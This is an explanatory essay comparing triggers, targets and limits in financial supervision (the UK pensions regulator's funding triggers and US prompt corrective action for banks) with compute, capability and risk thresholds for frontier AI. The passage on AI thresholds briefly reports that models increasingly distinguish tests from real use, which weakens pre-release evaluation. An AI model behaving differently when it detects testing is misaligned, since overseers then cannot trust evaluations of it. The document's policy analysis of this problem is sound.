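# Triggers and targets in the supervision of frontier AI capabilities

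## What is the difference between a trigger and a target?

In the supervision of firms, a trigger is a value of some measured quantity that prompts officials to look more closely at a firm that crosses it. A target is a value the firm is expected to reach. Bank, insurance and pension supervisors have long used both, and since 2023 governments have set similar thresholds for companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

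The measured quantity is an indicator, which a supervisor tracks as a sign of risk, such as a bank's capital ratio, the amount of computation used to build a model, or a model's score on a test. A limit is stricter than a trigger or a target because it is a value that a firm must not cross, with a fixed consequence if it does.

Supervision is narrower than regulation. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes it as combining two powers. Officials can demand information that a firm has not made public, outside any formal investigation, and they can use their own judgement about what to do with it. The practice developed in banking, where supervisors read internal risk assessments, interview staff at all levels and require changes when a pattern worries them. An inspector who checks a factory's emissions against a legal limit can get the information but has little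 discretion over how to respond to it.

Wills lists several drawbacks of discretion. Firms may not know how to comply, and officials may decide arbitrarily or become too deferential to an industry that pays far better than the state. The longer article behind the essay, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore reserves supervision for cases where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim.

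### One number, four uses

Suppose a supervisor calculates every bank's own funds as a percentage of its assets, and the rulebook contains the figure 8% (invented for this example). One bank reports 7.6%. What happens next depends on how the supervisor uses the 8%.

| Use of the 8% | What the bank must do | What the supervisor does | Who has to prove what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator only | Report its ratio | Records it and compares it with other banks | Nobody has to prove anything |
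| Trigger | Answer questions and hand over documents; it has no duty to raise the ratio | Examines the bank, then decides whether anything is wrong | The supervisor has to show why the bank should change |
| Target | Raise the ratio to 8%, usually by an agreed date | Checks progress | The bank has to show a credible route to 8%, or justify the shortfall |
| Limit | Accept the fixed consequence, say a halt to dividends | Confirms the ratio and applies the consequence | The supervisor has to prove the 7.6% and nothing more |

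A bank at 8.4% has done what the rule requires if 8% is a target or a limit. If 8% is a trigger, the bank may still be badly run, and officials can still visit it, though they will probably spend their time elsewhere. A bank that mistakes the trigger for a target can therefore raise its ratio by half a point and consider itself cleared, even though nobody has examined it.

### From a closer look to a fixed consequence

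People use the word "trigger" for two different arrangements. In one, crossing a threshold commits the supervisor to an examination whose outcome is open. In the other, crossing it compels a set action regardless of what an examination would have found, so the trigger is effectively a limit.

The ambiguity is common in the literature on AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and applies more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. One of its examples fits this definition, since US banks with $250 billion or more in total assets come under heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. But the report also cites the US legal limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products, which does not fit, because a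 toy above that limit breaks the law without any further inquiry.

Other regimes range from scrutiny to compulsion. The UK Pensions Regulator was near the scrutiny end in 2006, when it announced that its funding triggers "are not and should not be seen as targets", as the trade publication IPE reported. The EU's AI Act sets fixed duties for models above a compute threshold, but most of those listed in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) are duties to test, assess and report. UK nuclear safety mixes scrutiny and compulsion, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes. A risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which leaves much to judgement. At the compulsory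 end, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute thresholds at which a pause in AI development would begin.

### Five choices behind a trigger

A supervisor who wants a trigger has to decide what to measure, what threshold to set, whether to publish it, what scrutiny follows when it is crossed, and who may act on the result. A regime can go wrong in any of these decisions.

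Bommasani and colleagues sort the quantities an AI trigger could measure into properties of the developer (its headcount), the resources used (money or computation), the model (its test results) and the impact (its number of users). They would start from the policy's aim and then ask when the quantity first becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. The outside check matters because a firm that alone decides whether a rule covers it may well decide that it is not covered. They point to an earlier AI policy in New York where this seems to have happened on a large scale.

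A threshold is hard to set because it divides cases at a single point, while risk mostly rises smoothly. A low threshold causes false alarms on safe cases, and a high one misses dangerous cases. Heim and Koessler add that it isn't obvious whether a threshold for AI should rise or fall over the years. It could need to fall because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation, or to rise if models above it turn out to be harmless.

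Publishing a threshold early lets developers prepare for the duties beyond it, but they can also arrange to stay just short of it. When many firms do this, they cluster on the favourable side, a pattern known as bunching. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists such gaming among the weaknesses of schemes that classify AI systems for regulation.

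The scrutiny can range from a letter to a long inspection. Koessler and colleagues mention notifying the company's board or the regulator, and running an extra round of in-depth tests, possibly with outside testers. A company's self-assessment form also counts as scrutiny, though it will probably reveal less.

Finally, somebody has to be able to act on the findings. Wills imagines supervisors who begin by spreading good safety practice between developers and who could later, if they found serious risks, delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Under a company's voluntary policy, the developer examines its own model and also decides what to do about it. Official power doesn't guarantee action either, because a supervisor who sees a problem may deal with it late or never, which is called forbearance.

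### What there is to measure in a frontier AI model

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts using data. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, so the category changes as models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general tests, but acknowledges that some systems could score poorly on those tests and still be dangerous in a particular field. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for parameters or computation. It adds that the boundary shifts with the tools and permissions people give a model, as well as with technical progress.

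Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week at that speed. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips.

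A capability evaluation tests what the finished model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in real software. The result depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out the most a model can do, through better prompts, tools or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, that models that fail when given a bare question and no tools often succeed with a better set-up. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Testers therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether the model or the test was weak.

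### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Three kinds of threshold have emerged for frontier AI, based on compute, capability and risk. Koessler and colleagues connect the three. More compute tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, so compute can serve as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Each is harder to measure than the one before. Anyone with the records can count compute, but it is only distantly related to harm. Estimates of risk, which is what people care about, are still highly unreliable.

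A compute threshold is a trigger set in FLOP. Koessler and colleagues would use it as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler argue that crossing it should lead to notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the results should determine which safeguards a model needs. They think compute is too crude to determine this on its own, since some models trained with enormous amounts of it may pose little danger, while others trained with much less may be very dangerous.

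A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator says more scrutiny or stronger safeguards are due. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the AI company Anthropic's policy, which tied these levels to a higher standard of safeguards. One level was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Such a threshold differs from a pure trigger because the company has fixed the response in advance. The judgement lies in deciding whether a model has reached the level.

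A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone will accept. Koessler and colleagues give the example that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Applying this threshold would require knowing how many attackers there are, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared, as well as what the model can do. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for deciding when a model needs more safety measures, but think they are still immature.

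Developers and researchers use these terms loosely. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI called its own lines "risk thresholds" in 2023, although it had defined them by what a model can do. Researchers also define "threshold" differently. For Bommasani and colleagues, crossing one leads to more scrutiny, while for Koessler and colleagues it makes additional safety measures necessary. Most of the difference between a trigger and a limit is whether crossing it leads to scrutiny or requires more safety measures.

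### Why AI pushes regulators towards triggers

A regulator that sets a target or a limit has to name a level of something measurable and defend it. Aviation regulators in the United States can say that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI has no equivalent, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of direct statements about the likelihood and severity of harm.

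At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments declared that they would identify the thresholds at which risks from frontier AI become severe, and 16 companies promised to set thresholds of their own. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2026 nobody had published an authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds.

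Companies mostly describe their thresholds in words rather than numbers. In the cyberattack thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collect, a model crosses the line when it gives attackers "sufficient uplift" (Google), "material uplift" (Amazon) or "meaningful uplift" (Microsoft), where uplift means help beyond what they could manage without the model. Magic, a smaller developer, did give a number, a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure, but someone would still have to measure that cost. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports a similar problem with one Anthropic threshold, on the automation of AI research, which specified a fairly precise quantity but not how the company would measure it.

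Waiting for better numbers is also risky. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that don't work, while delay can leave society exposed to serious harm. A trigger seems to offer a way out, because the regulator claims only that models above the line are worth examining, not that all of them are dangerous or that every model below it is safe. The regulator also learns something from each examination. Wills similarly argues that supervision in general lets officials build expertise now and hold off on rigid rules.

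A poor indicator still does damage, and the damage is worse when it misses a dangerous model than when it flags a harmless one. An examination can clear the harmless model, though this takes some time and money. But nobody examines a dangerous model that stays below the threshold, so nothing in the procedure corrects the mistake. Even above the threshold, examiners have to rely on capability evaluations, and Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

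A bank's capital ratio measures money that can absorb losses, while an AI model's test score is one step removed from harm and its training compute is two steps removed. Does a trigger still work when its indicator is that poor? Much of the practical evidence on how triggers behave comes from supervising pensions, banks and insurers, where the indicators were better than these but still far from perfect.

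## What happened when the UK pensions regulator replaced a uniform funding minimum with triggers?

A defined-benefit pension scheme promises its members an income in retirement, usually based on their final salary and years of service. Trustees look after the money, and the employer has to cover any shortfall. Nobody knows exactly how much a scheme will need, since that depends on how long the members live and what the investments earn. A one-year increase in life expectancy can raise a scheme's liabilities by 3–4%, according to *The Pensions Regulator* (2007), a review by the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for the UK Parliament. The supervisor's main indicator is therefore an estimate.

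### From one minimum to thousands of targets

The Pensions Act 1995 applied the same funding test to every scheme. This test, the Minimum Funding Requirement, required a scheme's assets to at least equal its liabilities, calculated using assumptions prescribed by law. Parliament passed the Act after about £440 million went missing from the pension funds of Robert Maxwell's companies, affecting 32,000 members.

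The test turned out too weak. A scheme could pass it and still be unable to buy its members' pensions from an insurer if the employer collapsed, and several employers did collapse. Because the law fixed its assumptions, the test also left trustees little room to account for a scheme's own circumstances, such as an employer that might soon fail.

The regulator at the time, the Occupational Pensions Regulatory Authority (Opra), issued guidance telling pension professionals to report every breach of the rules. It received more than 56,000 reports in five years and felt obliged to give each one some attention, though few involved a real risk to members. Opra tried scoring cases by risk, but the method was too mechanical and the scores didn't match its judgement of which cases were dangerous.

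The Pensions Act 2004 replaced both the uniform funding minimum and the regulator. The new Pensions Regulator opened in April 2005, and the new funding rules covered valuations dated 22 September 2005 or later, as The Treasurer (2006), a magazine for corporate finance staff, explained. Each scheme's trustees now set their own funding target, the amount the scheme should hold today to pay the pensions its members have earned so far. The law calls this target technical provisions. The trustees take an actuary's advice, choose prudent assumptions and allow for the strength of the employer, since a weak company may not survive to make up the difference if the assumptions prove wrong. If the assets fall short of the target, the trustees write a recovery plan setting out what the employer will pay and when the gap will close. They must send it to the regulator within 15 months of the valuation.

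The Act did not specify how long a plan should last. It also gave trustees the lead in setting the contribution rate. Companies had often controlled that rate or held a veto over it, as Moray Sharp and Jerome Melcer of the consultancy Lane Clark & Peacock pointed out in The Treasurer that October.

So every scheme still had a target, but its trustees had chosen it, and the regulator had to decide which of these many choices to question. The Pensions Regulator's *Occupational defined benefit scheme funding analysis 2025 annex* (2025) lists 2,125 recovery plans from the first year of valuations alone.

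### Four triggers

The regulator consulted on its approach until late January 2006 and published the result on 4 May. It set one trigger for technical provisions and three for recovery plans. In *Regulating Pension Scheme Funding*, a talk on the regulator's behalf, Low (2007) summarised them roughly as follows.

| Trigger | A plan trips it when |
| --- | --- |
| Technical provisions | They are low compared with two other valuations of the same pensions |
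| Length | The plan runs for more than ten years |
| Back-loading | Payments rise more steeply than they would if the employer paid a fixed share of its wage bill |
| Investment return | The plan counts on higher returns than a reasonable mix of assets would produce |

Schemes already had both of the other valuations. One is the figure for pension liabilities that the accounting standards FRS17 and IAS19 require in the employer's accounts. The company's directors choose its assumptions after taking actuarial advice. The other is the "section 179" valuation, which determines part of the levy that schemes pay to the Pension Protection Fund, which compensates members when an employer becomes insolvent.

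The regulator partly tailored even the trigger point to each scheme, setting it between the two figures. The Hundred Group, which represents finance directors of large UK companies, explained in *Current funding issues* (June 2006) that the trigger would be near the higher figure for a mature scheme with a weak employer and near the lower one for a young scheme with a strong employer.

In its consultation, the regulator had suggested a different trigger, set at 70–80% of the buy-out cost, which is what an insurer would charge to take on all of a scheme's pensions. That cost is probably the closest measure of what members would need if their employer failed. But it was hard to define, and some feared the trigger would be too high for many schemes, so the regulator kept it only as a cross-check. It accepted a somewhat less relevant measure because the figures were easy to collect, much as an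 AI regulator does when it uses training compute as a proxy for dangerous capability.

The regulator also told trustees that the triggers could not show whether they had been prudent. According to an earlier talk, *The New Funding Regime* (Low, 2006), the regulator said it would rather see prudent technical provisions and a longer recovery plan than less prudent provisions and a shorter plan. A plan of more than ten years could be right for a particular scheme.

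### A twelve-year plan goes through the filter

The recovery-plan triggers were part of a larger sorting system. In a typical month the regulator received about 2,500 queries and notifications, from changes of trustee to major corporate deals, and the National Audit Office found that its staff narrowed these to around 100 high-risk cases. Opra, its predecessor, had tried to spread its attention over about 1,000 reports a month. To keep decisions consistent, the new regulator wrote "business rules", which were sets of questions with trigger points for taking a case further. It had seen Opra's scoring system fail, so it deliberately left room for judgement after the rules had been applied.

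A hypothetical scheme has technical provisions of £120 million and assets of £96 million, leaving a shortfall of £24 million. Its liability is £115 million in the employer's accounts and £105 million on the section 179 basis. The trustees and the employer agree to close the shortfall with twelve annual payments of £2 million. For simplicity, this example ignores interest and investment growth.

The trustees enter the details on a form, and a largely automated check compares them with the triggers. Technical provisions are above both of the other valuations, the payments are level and the assumed return is modest. But the plan runs for twelve years, which trips one trigger.

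The regulator then ranks the plan against others that have tripped a trigger. If it ranks high enough, a case manager in the specialist funding team takes it on with a business adviser. An actuary would join if the technical provisions were in doubt, and sometimes a lawyer joins too. The team asks, usually in a conference call, for more information about the valuation, the employer's finances and the advice the trustees received. It wants to know whether the employer can reasonably afford more than £2 million a year; £2.4 million a year would close the gap in ten years.

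If the company had little spare cash but had given the trustees a claim on a warehouse in case it failed to pay, the team would probably accept the plan. The Pensions Regulator's *Scheme funding and clearance case studies* describes a real scheme like this, whose employer was a trade union. The regulator investigated because the plan was 15 years long. It found that the union was fairly strong but short of cash and that the trustees had secured an asset as backing, so it concluded that the longer plan was justified.

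If the company had instead been paying large dividends, the team would have pressed for higher contributions. As a last resort the regulator could impose a schedule of payments, but up to October 2007 it had mostly relied on the threat of using its powers. It also sampled plans that had not tripped a trigger, and could open a case for other reasons, such as a tip-off. Sampling is useful alongside any trigger because it is one of the few ways to learn about cases the trigger misses.

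### Most plans tripped something

The regulator's first results, in October 2006, covered 17 plans running from six months to 22 years. Eleven had tripped at least one trigger. By the end of July 2007 the regulator had received well over a thousand plans, and only 30% had tripped no triggers, Low reported. In most of the triggered cases the regulator needed to take only minimal action, according to *Regulator Releases Data On Experience Of Scheme Funding* (2007), a summary of the regulator's analysis by the law firm CMS.

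The proportion of plans that tripped a trigger stayed high. It was 70% in the first year of valuations, 52% in the second and 60% in the third, according to the regulator's own figures in *Regulators 2009 recovery plan report* (2009). Applied to the number of plans in The Pensions Regulator's later tables, these percentages give roughly 1,490, 980 and 1,100 plans. The regulator's funding team had 18 members in November 2006, though it was growing.

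The triggers flagged 70% of cases, so they didn't narrow the field much. Most of the selection must have happened afterwards, when staff ranked the triggered plans and decided which ones to pursue. Most of the triggered plans needed little action, so many were probably false alarms that staff could dismiss after a short look. We can't tell whether the triggers also missed bad plans without the results of the sampling, which Low's talks don't include.

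Recovery plans got shorter around this time. The National Audit Office cites an April 2007 survey in which 94% of schemes planned to reach their new funding target within ten years, compared with 38% two years earlier. *UK pension plans halve recovery time*, a news item on Risk.net, reported that the expected recovery time fell from 15 years to seven and a half.

The figures don't separate the effect of the ten-year trigger from the effects of other changes around the same time. Schemes in deficit now had to write a plan and send it to the regulator, which might object. Trustees had more power over employers, and schemes had begun paying a levy that partly reflected their risk. Rising share prices had also shrunk many deficits.

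The published summaries do not show bunching either, which would appear here as many plans at exactly ten years and unusually few just above. They give the share of plans at ten years or less (more than 80%) and the average length (7.5 years), but not the share at exactly ten. The average suggests that many schemes settled on plans well under ten years, but it is still compatible with a cluster at ten.

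### Did the triggers steer behaviour?

In January 2006, while the consultation was still open, Aaron Punwani of Lane Clark & Peacock told the magazine Employee Benefits that the triggers could in some cases lead to less prudent funding decisions, because schemes would come under pressure to stick to a ten-year plan. Charlie Massey, the regulator's strategic development director, replied that some schemes might need more than ten years, and that the regulator would sometimes decide not to intervene when a scheme met a trigger.

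His answer doesn't fully address the objection. Punwani was worried about what trustees would do to avoid scrutiny, and a promise of a fair hearing only helps if they are willing to have one.

The invented scheme shows how this could work. Suppose its trustees want to avoid the regulator's scrutiny. They assume slightly higher investment returns, which lowers technical provisions from £120 million to £116 million. The gap is now £20 million, which ten annual payments of £2 million will close. Technical provisions are still above the £115 million in the accounts, so the plan sets off no triggers. The employer pays the same amount each year but stops two years earlier, and the scheme's target is £4 million lower. The regulator had said it wanted the opposite, a prudent target and as much time as the employer needed to reach it.

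The Hundred Group welcomed the regulator's approach overall and noted the assurance that the triggers were not targets. But it also worried that they might influence behaviour anyway, and that the choice of the accounting standards FRS17 and IAS19 would affect how companies funded their schemes and how the schemes invested. It didn't explain how. Perhaps directors, who choose the assumptions behind the accounting figure, would have a reason to keep it low, or schemes would buy assets that move in line with it.

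In public at least, the regulator responded by repeating its message. It had included the message in the May statement, and six months later Low told actuaries, "Our triggers are not your targets." *Pensions regulator sounds governance alert* reported that the regulator also denied having created a new minimum funding standard.

There are some signs that people still planned around the triggers. In October 2006 Sharp and Melcer warned readers of The Treasurer that trustees might have to justify themselves to the regulator if they accepted a funding target below the accounting measure or a plan longer than ten years. Their worked example was exactly at both thresholds, with a £100 million target equal to the accounting measure and a £20 million deficit that the company would pay off over ten years. The regulator's slides from 2009, on the website of the TUC, Britain's trade union federation,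 also included an example of a flexible plan for a company short of cash, in which payments rose from £1 million to £2 million a year and covered a £14 million deficit in exactly ten years.

CMS also noted that average technical provisions in the 2007 data were close to the FRS17 figure. This evidence is weak, as is the rest. Trustees might have ended up near both figures without any triggers, because ten is a round number and every finance director already had the accounting liability.

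The strongest claim came in 2013, when Patrick Bloomfield of the consultancy Hymans Robertson told IPE that the ten-year trigger might have "inadvertently encouraged" trustees and employers to take more investment risk to justify lower technical provisions. That would be the manoeuvre in the invented example. He said schemes that had done this suffered when government bond yields moved against them. He seems to have been well placed to see this, but the interview contains no figures, and it isn't clear how many schemes he had in mind.

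The National Audit Office found that the regulator had not routinely published its decisions on individual schemes, partly because it wanted to minimise gaming. The regulator worried that if it accepted a certain funding level in one case, schemes with much more money might cut their funding to match. The auditors understood this concern but wanted trustees to know what the regulator expected, so they recommended more openness as the system matured. In September 2007 the regulator's board agreed to publish its future formal determinations unless there was a special reason not to.

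### The ten-year line in a recession

In 2008 the regulator proposed another trigger, for plans that made weak assumptions about how long members would live, but dropped it as a primary trigger the same year. Figures from Low's 2007 talk suggest that a threshold would have been hard to choose. Actuaries used three standard projections, the short, medium and long cohort, which made different assumptions about how long a recent rapid rise in life expectancy would continue. Of 1,138 plans, 33% made no allowance for this rise continuing, 11% used the short cohort, 55% used the medium and only three plans used the long. A trigger for assumptions weaker than the medium cohort would have caught 44% of plans, and one for assumptions weaker than the long cohort would have caught more than 99%.

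A separate trigger for longevity also had a problem of principle, because it would have flagged schemes that the regulator had no wish to challenge. Trustees could make up for a weak assumption about longevity by being more cautious elsewhere, and the regulator had said that it wouldn't challenge a single assumption if technical provisions looked prudent overall.

The financial crisis then left employers with less cash and larger pension deficits. *Whip issue 8*, a newsletter from the law firm Travers Smith, recorded a call for the regulator to raise its ten-year trigger to 15 years. David Norgrove, the regulator's chair, refused. In June 2009 he told a conference of the Confederation of British Industry, the employers' lobby, that moving the trigger would turn it into a "target, a moveable benchmark", IPE reported.

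Employers can afford less in a recession, which would be a reason to extend a ten-year target but not to move a trigger, because a recession is when the regulator should be looking at more plans. Norgrove accepted that tighter finances would mean more scrutiny. In 2009 the regulator relaxed its treatment of the plans themselves, not the trigger. It would consider plans case by case and was open to back-loaded payments, so long as trustees didn't cut their technical provisions to make a plan look affordable.

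Schemes used the extra time, and the average plan lengthened from 7.3 years in 2007 to 8.4 in 2008 and then 9.4, according to Towler's *Recovery plan duration continues to grow*. By 2012 more than a third of schemes in a survey by the accountancy firm Baker Tilly had plans of over ten years, including one in ten with plans of over 15. The trigger didn't stop employers from going past ten years when money was short, whatever influence it had in good years. Some people still saw it as a rule. *Third of recovery plans breach regulator's guidance*, the Professional Pensions article that reported the survey, called it a "ten-year limit".

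The technical-provisions trigger had a less visible problem, which was that it became easier to satisfy just as employers were getting weaker. According to *Regulators 2009 recovery plan report*, the regulator saw no material increase in the number of schemes tripping it despite the crisis, and put this down partly to technical factors in the calculation. The FRS17 accounting standard is a likely cause. It discounts future pensions using the yields on high-quality corporate bonds, which rose sharply in the credit crisis. Higher yields reduced the liability in the accounts, although members were still owed the same pensions. In June 2009 the regulator warned that the FRS17 figure was probably no longer prudent enough without adjustment.

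Norgrove's successor, Michael O'Higgins, dropped the ten-year trigger. IPE reported his explanation that the regulator had never expected schemes to be fully funded within ten years and had only used the figure to pick out plans for scrutiny. Stapleton reported in *Regulator relaxes scrutiny on ten-year deficit recovery plans* that plans of ten years or longer would no longer automatically get extra scrutiny, and that the regulator "fully expected" some to lengthen as a result. The regulator's 2013 annual statement confirmed that it was moving from individual triggers to a suite of risk indicators, including whether a scheme was taking more investment risk than its employer could support. Bloomfield thought the old trigger had encouraged this kind of risk.

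Politics probably played a part too. The government was about to give the regulator a new legal objective of minimising any harm from pension funding to employers' sustainable growth. A trigger that many people took for a ten-year deadline would have been hard to reconcile with that objective.

### A hidden indicator, then a published one

In 2014 the regulator adopted a funding risk indicator and withheld the details, partly over fears that employers would go right up to its threshold. Because trustees didn't know the threshold, they could no longer trim a plan to just meet it. But they also couldn't tell in advance whether a plan would attract the regulator's attention, and outsiders couldn't check whether the indicator picked the right schemes. Withholding the details went against the National Audit Office's request for more transparency seven years earlier.

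In 2024 the regulator went back to a published threshold. Trustees can now submit a valuation by one of two routes. Fast Track is for schemes that meet a published set of parameters, and the regulator is less likely to question their valuations. Bespoke gives trustees more freedom, but they have to explain their choices in more detail. Choosing Bespoke doesn't breach any rule, so the Fast Track parameters are still a trigger, though trustees have an obvious incentive to meet them.

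One of the parameters sets a minimum for technical provisions as a percentage of low-dependency liabilities, which are roughly the amount a scheme would need to hold to pay its pensions without expecting further money from the employer. The minimum varies with the scheme's duration, the average time until it pays the benefits, and is 92% at a duration of 15 years.

Suppose the invented scheme has a duration of 15 and low-dependency liabilities of £130 million. Its technical provisions must then be at least £119.6 million. The original £120 million passes but the trimmed £116 million does not, so the trustees who avoided attention in 2006 would now have to explain themselves. If the low-dependency liabilities were £125 million, however, the minimum would be £115 million and the trimmed figure would pass, because any scheme above the minimum can still reduce its provisions to that level.

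The regulator estimated that 62% of schemes met the Fast Track parameters in March 2023. If that holds, far fewer will need a closer look than in 2007, when 70% of plans tripped at least one trigger, though rising interest rates had also left schemes much better funded by 2023. By 17 November 2025, 28 of 34 early submissions under the new rules had used Fast Track. That is weak evidence of how schemes overall will file, because the sample is small and schemes with simple valuations may well file first. The count also doesn't show whether any trustees lowered their technical provisions to the minimum.

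The parameters are still based on market conditions in March 2023. After 2008, a change in bond yields loosened the FRS17 trigger, though no one had decided to loosen it. Market changes could likewise loosen or tighten the Fast Track percentages until the regulator recalculates them.

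## What happened when bank and insurance supervisors tied their attention to financial ratios?

The UK pensions regulator's triggers committed it only to look more closely at a funding plan. US bank supervisors in the 1980s had a different problem, because they often saw what was wrong with a weak bank but let it keep operating. Such forbearance is tempting because closing a bank makes the loss visible at once, while waiting leaves some hope of recovery. If the bank doesn't recover, the loss has usually grown, and the deposit insurance fund pays for it.

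The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined a sample of 72 cases of banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half of them, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying causes. The regulators could choose among many enforcement actions but preferred to work informally with banks. GAO concluded that they could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases. It recommended a "tripwire system" that would tie prompt and forceful action to specific unsafe practices.

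Congress adopted only part of this. A law passed later in 1991 created a regime called prompt corrective action, which ties compulsory steps to a bank's capital. It also required regulators to set standards for management, pay and the quality of a bank's loans. These standards covered the unsafe practices that had worried GAO, but amendments in 1994 left regulators considerable freedom over how and when to enforce them.

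### What prompt corrective action requires

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) sets out the five capital categories for banks as they stood that year. The total and Tier 1 capital ratios divide a bank's loss-absorbing capital by assets weighted for risk, and the leverage ratio divides it by total assets. Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' equity, while total capital also includes items such as some long-term debt.

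| Category | Total capital ratio | Tier 1 ratio | Leverage ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

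One weak ratio is enough to put a bank in a lower capital category. For example, a fast-growing bank with 9% total capital and 6% Tier 1 capital is undercapitalised if its leverage ratio is 3.5%.

Two steps are largely automatic. Every undercapitalised bank must produce a plan to restore its capital, and regulators generally have to close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days. Regulators have discretion over other steps. They can make a bank dismiss directors or officers who are unable to turn it around. After giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, they can move a bank into a lower category for unsafe practices, even if its ratios are fine.

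In practice the last line is a limit, and it seems to help prevent forbearance. Regulators told GAO that the rule gave state officials the power to close banks despite heavy pressure to wait. The 90 days' notice also let potential buyers inspect a failing bank, which led to higher bids.

### Capital fell after everything else

The regime had its first serious test in the financial crisis. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories, and 270 of them failed. Another 25 banks failed without ever being classed as undercapitalised. Of the 299 that did not fail, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the list of problem banks at the end of the period, and 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund. The other 30, about 5% of the 569, were open and out of trouble.

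All 270 banks that failed after tripping a trigger cost the deposit insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for banks that failed without tripping one. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower under prompt corrective action, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These figures probably understate what the regime achieved. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund, said banks often held extra capital to avoid crossing the thresholds. A bank that survived because of this extra capital would not be among the 569. But for banks that crossed a threshold, the compulsory steps mostly came too late to save the bank or the fund's money.

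The delay comes from how banks record losses. A bank's capital shrinks only when it recognises a loss, which happens some time after the borrower starts missing payments. GAO found that at the start of 2006, loans in arrears and similar bad assets were 0.72% of total assets at banks that later failed and 0.52% at healthy banks. By the end of 2007, before most of the failures, the figures were 3.18% and 1%. By mid-2009 they were 11.28% and 2.98%.

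Once capital began to fall, it fell fast. Nearly half of the banks that tripped the trigger and failed did so within two quarters of becoming undercapitalised. For 40%, regulators first applied the regime when the bank was already significantly or critically undercapitalised.

GAO also built a statistical model from indicators that researchers identified in the 1990s, such as earnings, bad loans and easily sold securities, and added its own measure of how concentrated a bank's lending was. For early 2008, the model gave banks that later failed without tripping the capital trigger an average 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with about 3% for healthy banks. That is a clear improvement on capital alone, although most banks with a 20% chance of failing would survive the year, so a supervisor who acted on that figure would usually be wrong.

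### Supervisors had mostly noticed

Regulators had already spotted most of these banks, so they needed more than a better indicator. Of 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010, 82.5% had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, typically for 631 days.

Supervisors took much longer to act on the warning. GAO looked at 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009. Half had received no enforcement action, formal or informal, until the last 180 days before they failed, and 28% had received none until the last 90. Among banks that failed later, the proportions fell to about 22% and 8%.

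One bank in GAO's case studies went on a watch list in December 2007. Its overall examination rating, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, dropped from 2 straight to 4 in December 2008. Regulators took their first enforcement action in June 2009, 18 months after the bank went on the watch list. The bank had plenty of capital on its books for most of that time, but by September 2009 it was undercapitalised, and it later failed.

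So regulators had continued to forbear during the long period before the capital trigger applied, even though the law was meant to end forbearance. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would force early action, and 23 of the 29 specialists it surveyed wanted the regime changed. The inspectors general were less critical of the regulators. In the review published by the Federal Reserve OIG (2011), they concluded that regulators had implemented the regime appropriately but that its reliance on capital, along with the sudden downturn, had made it less effective.

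### Silicon Valley Bank

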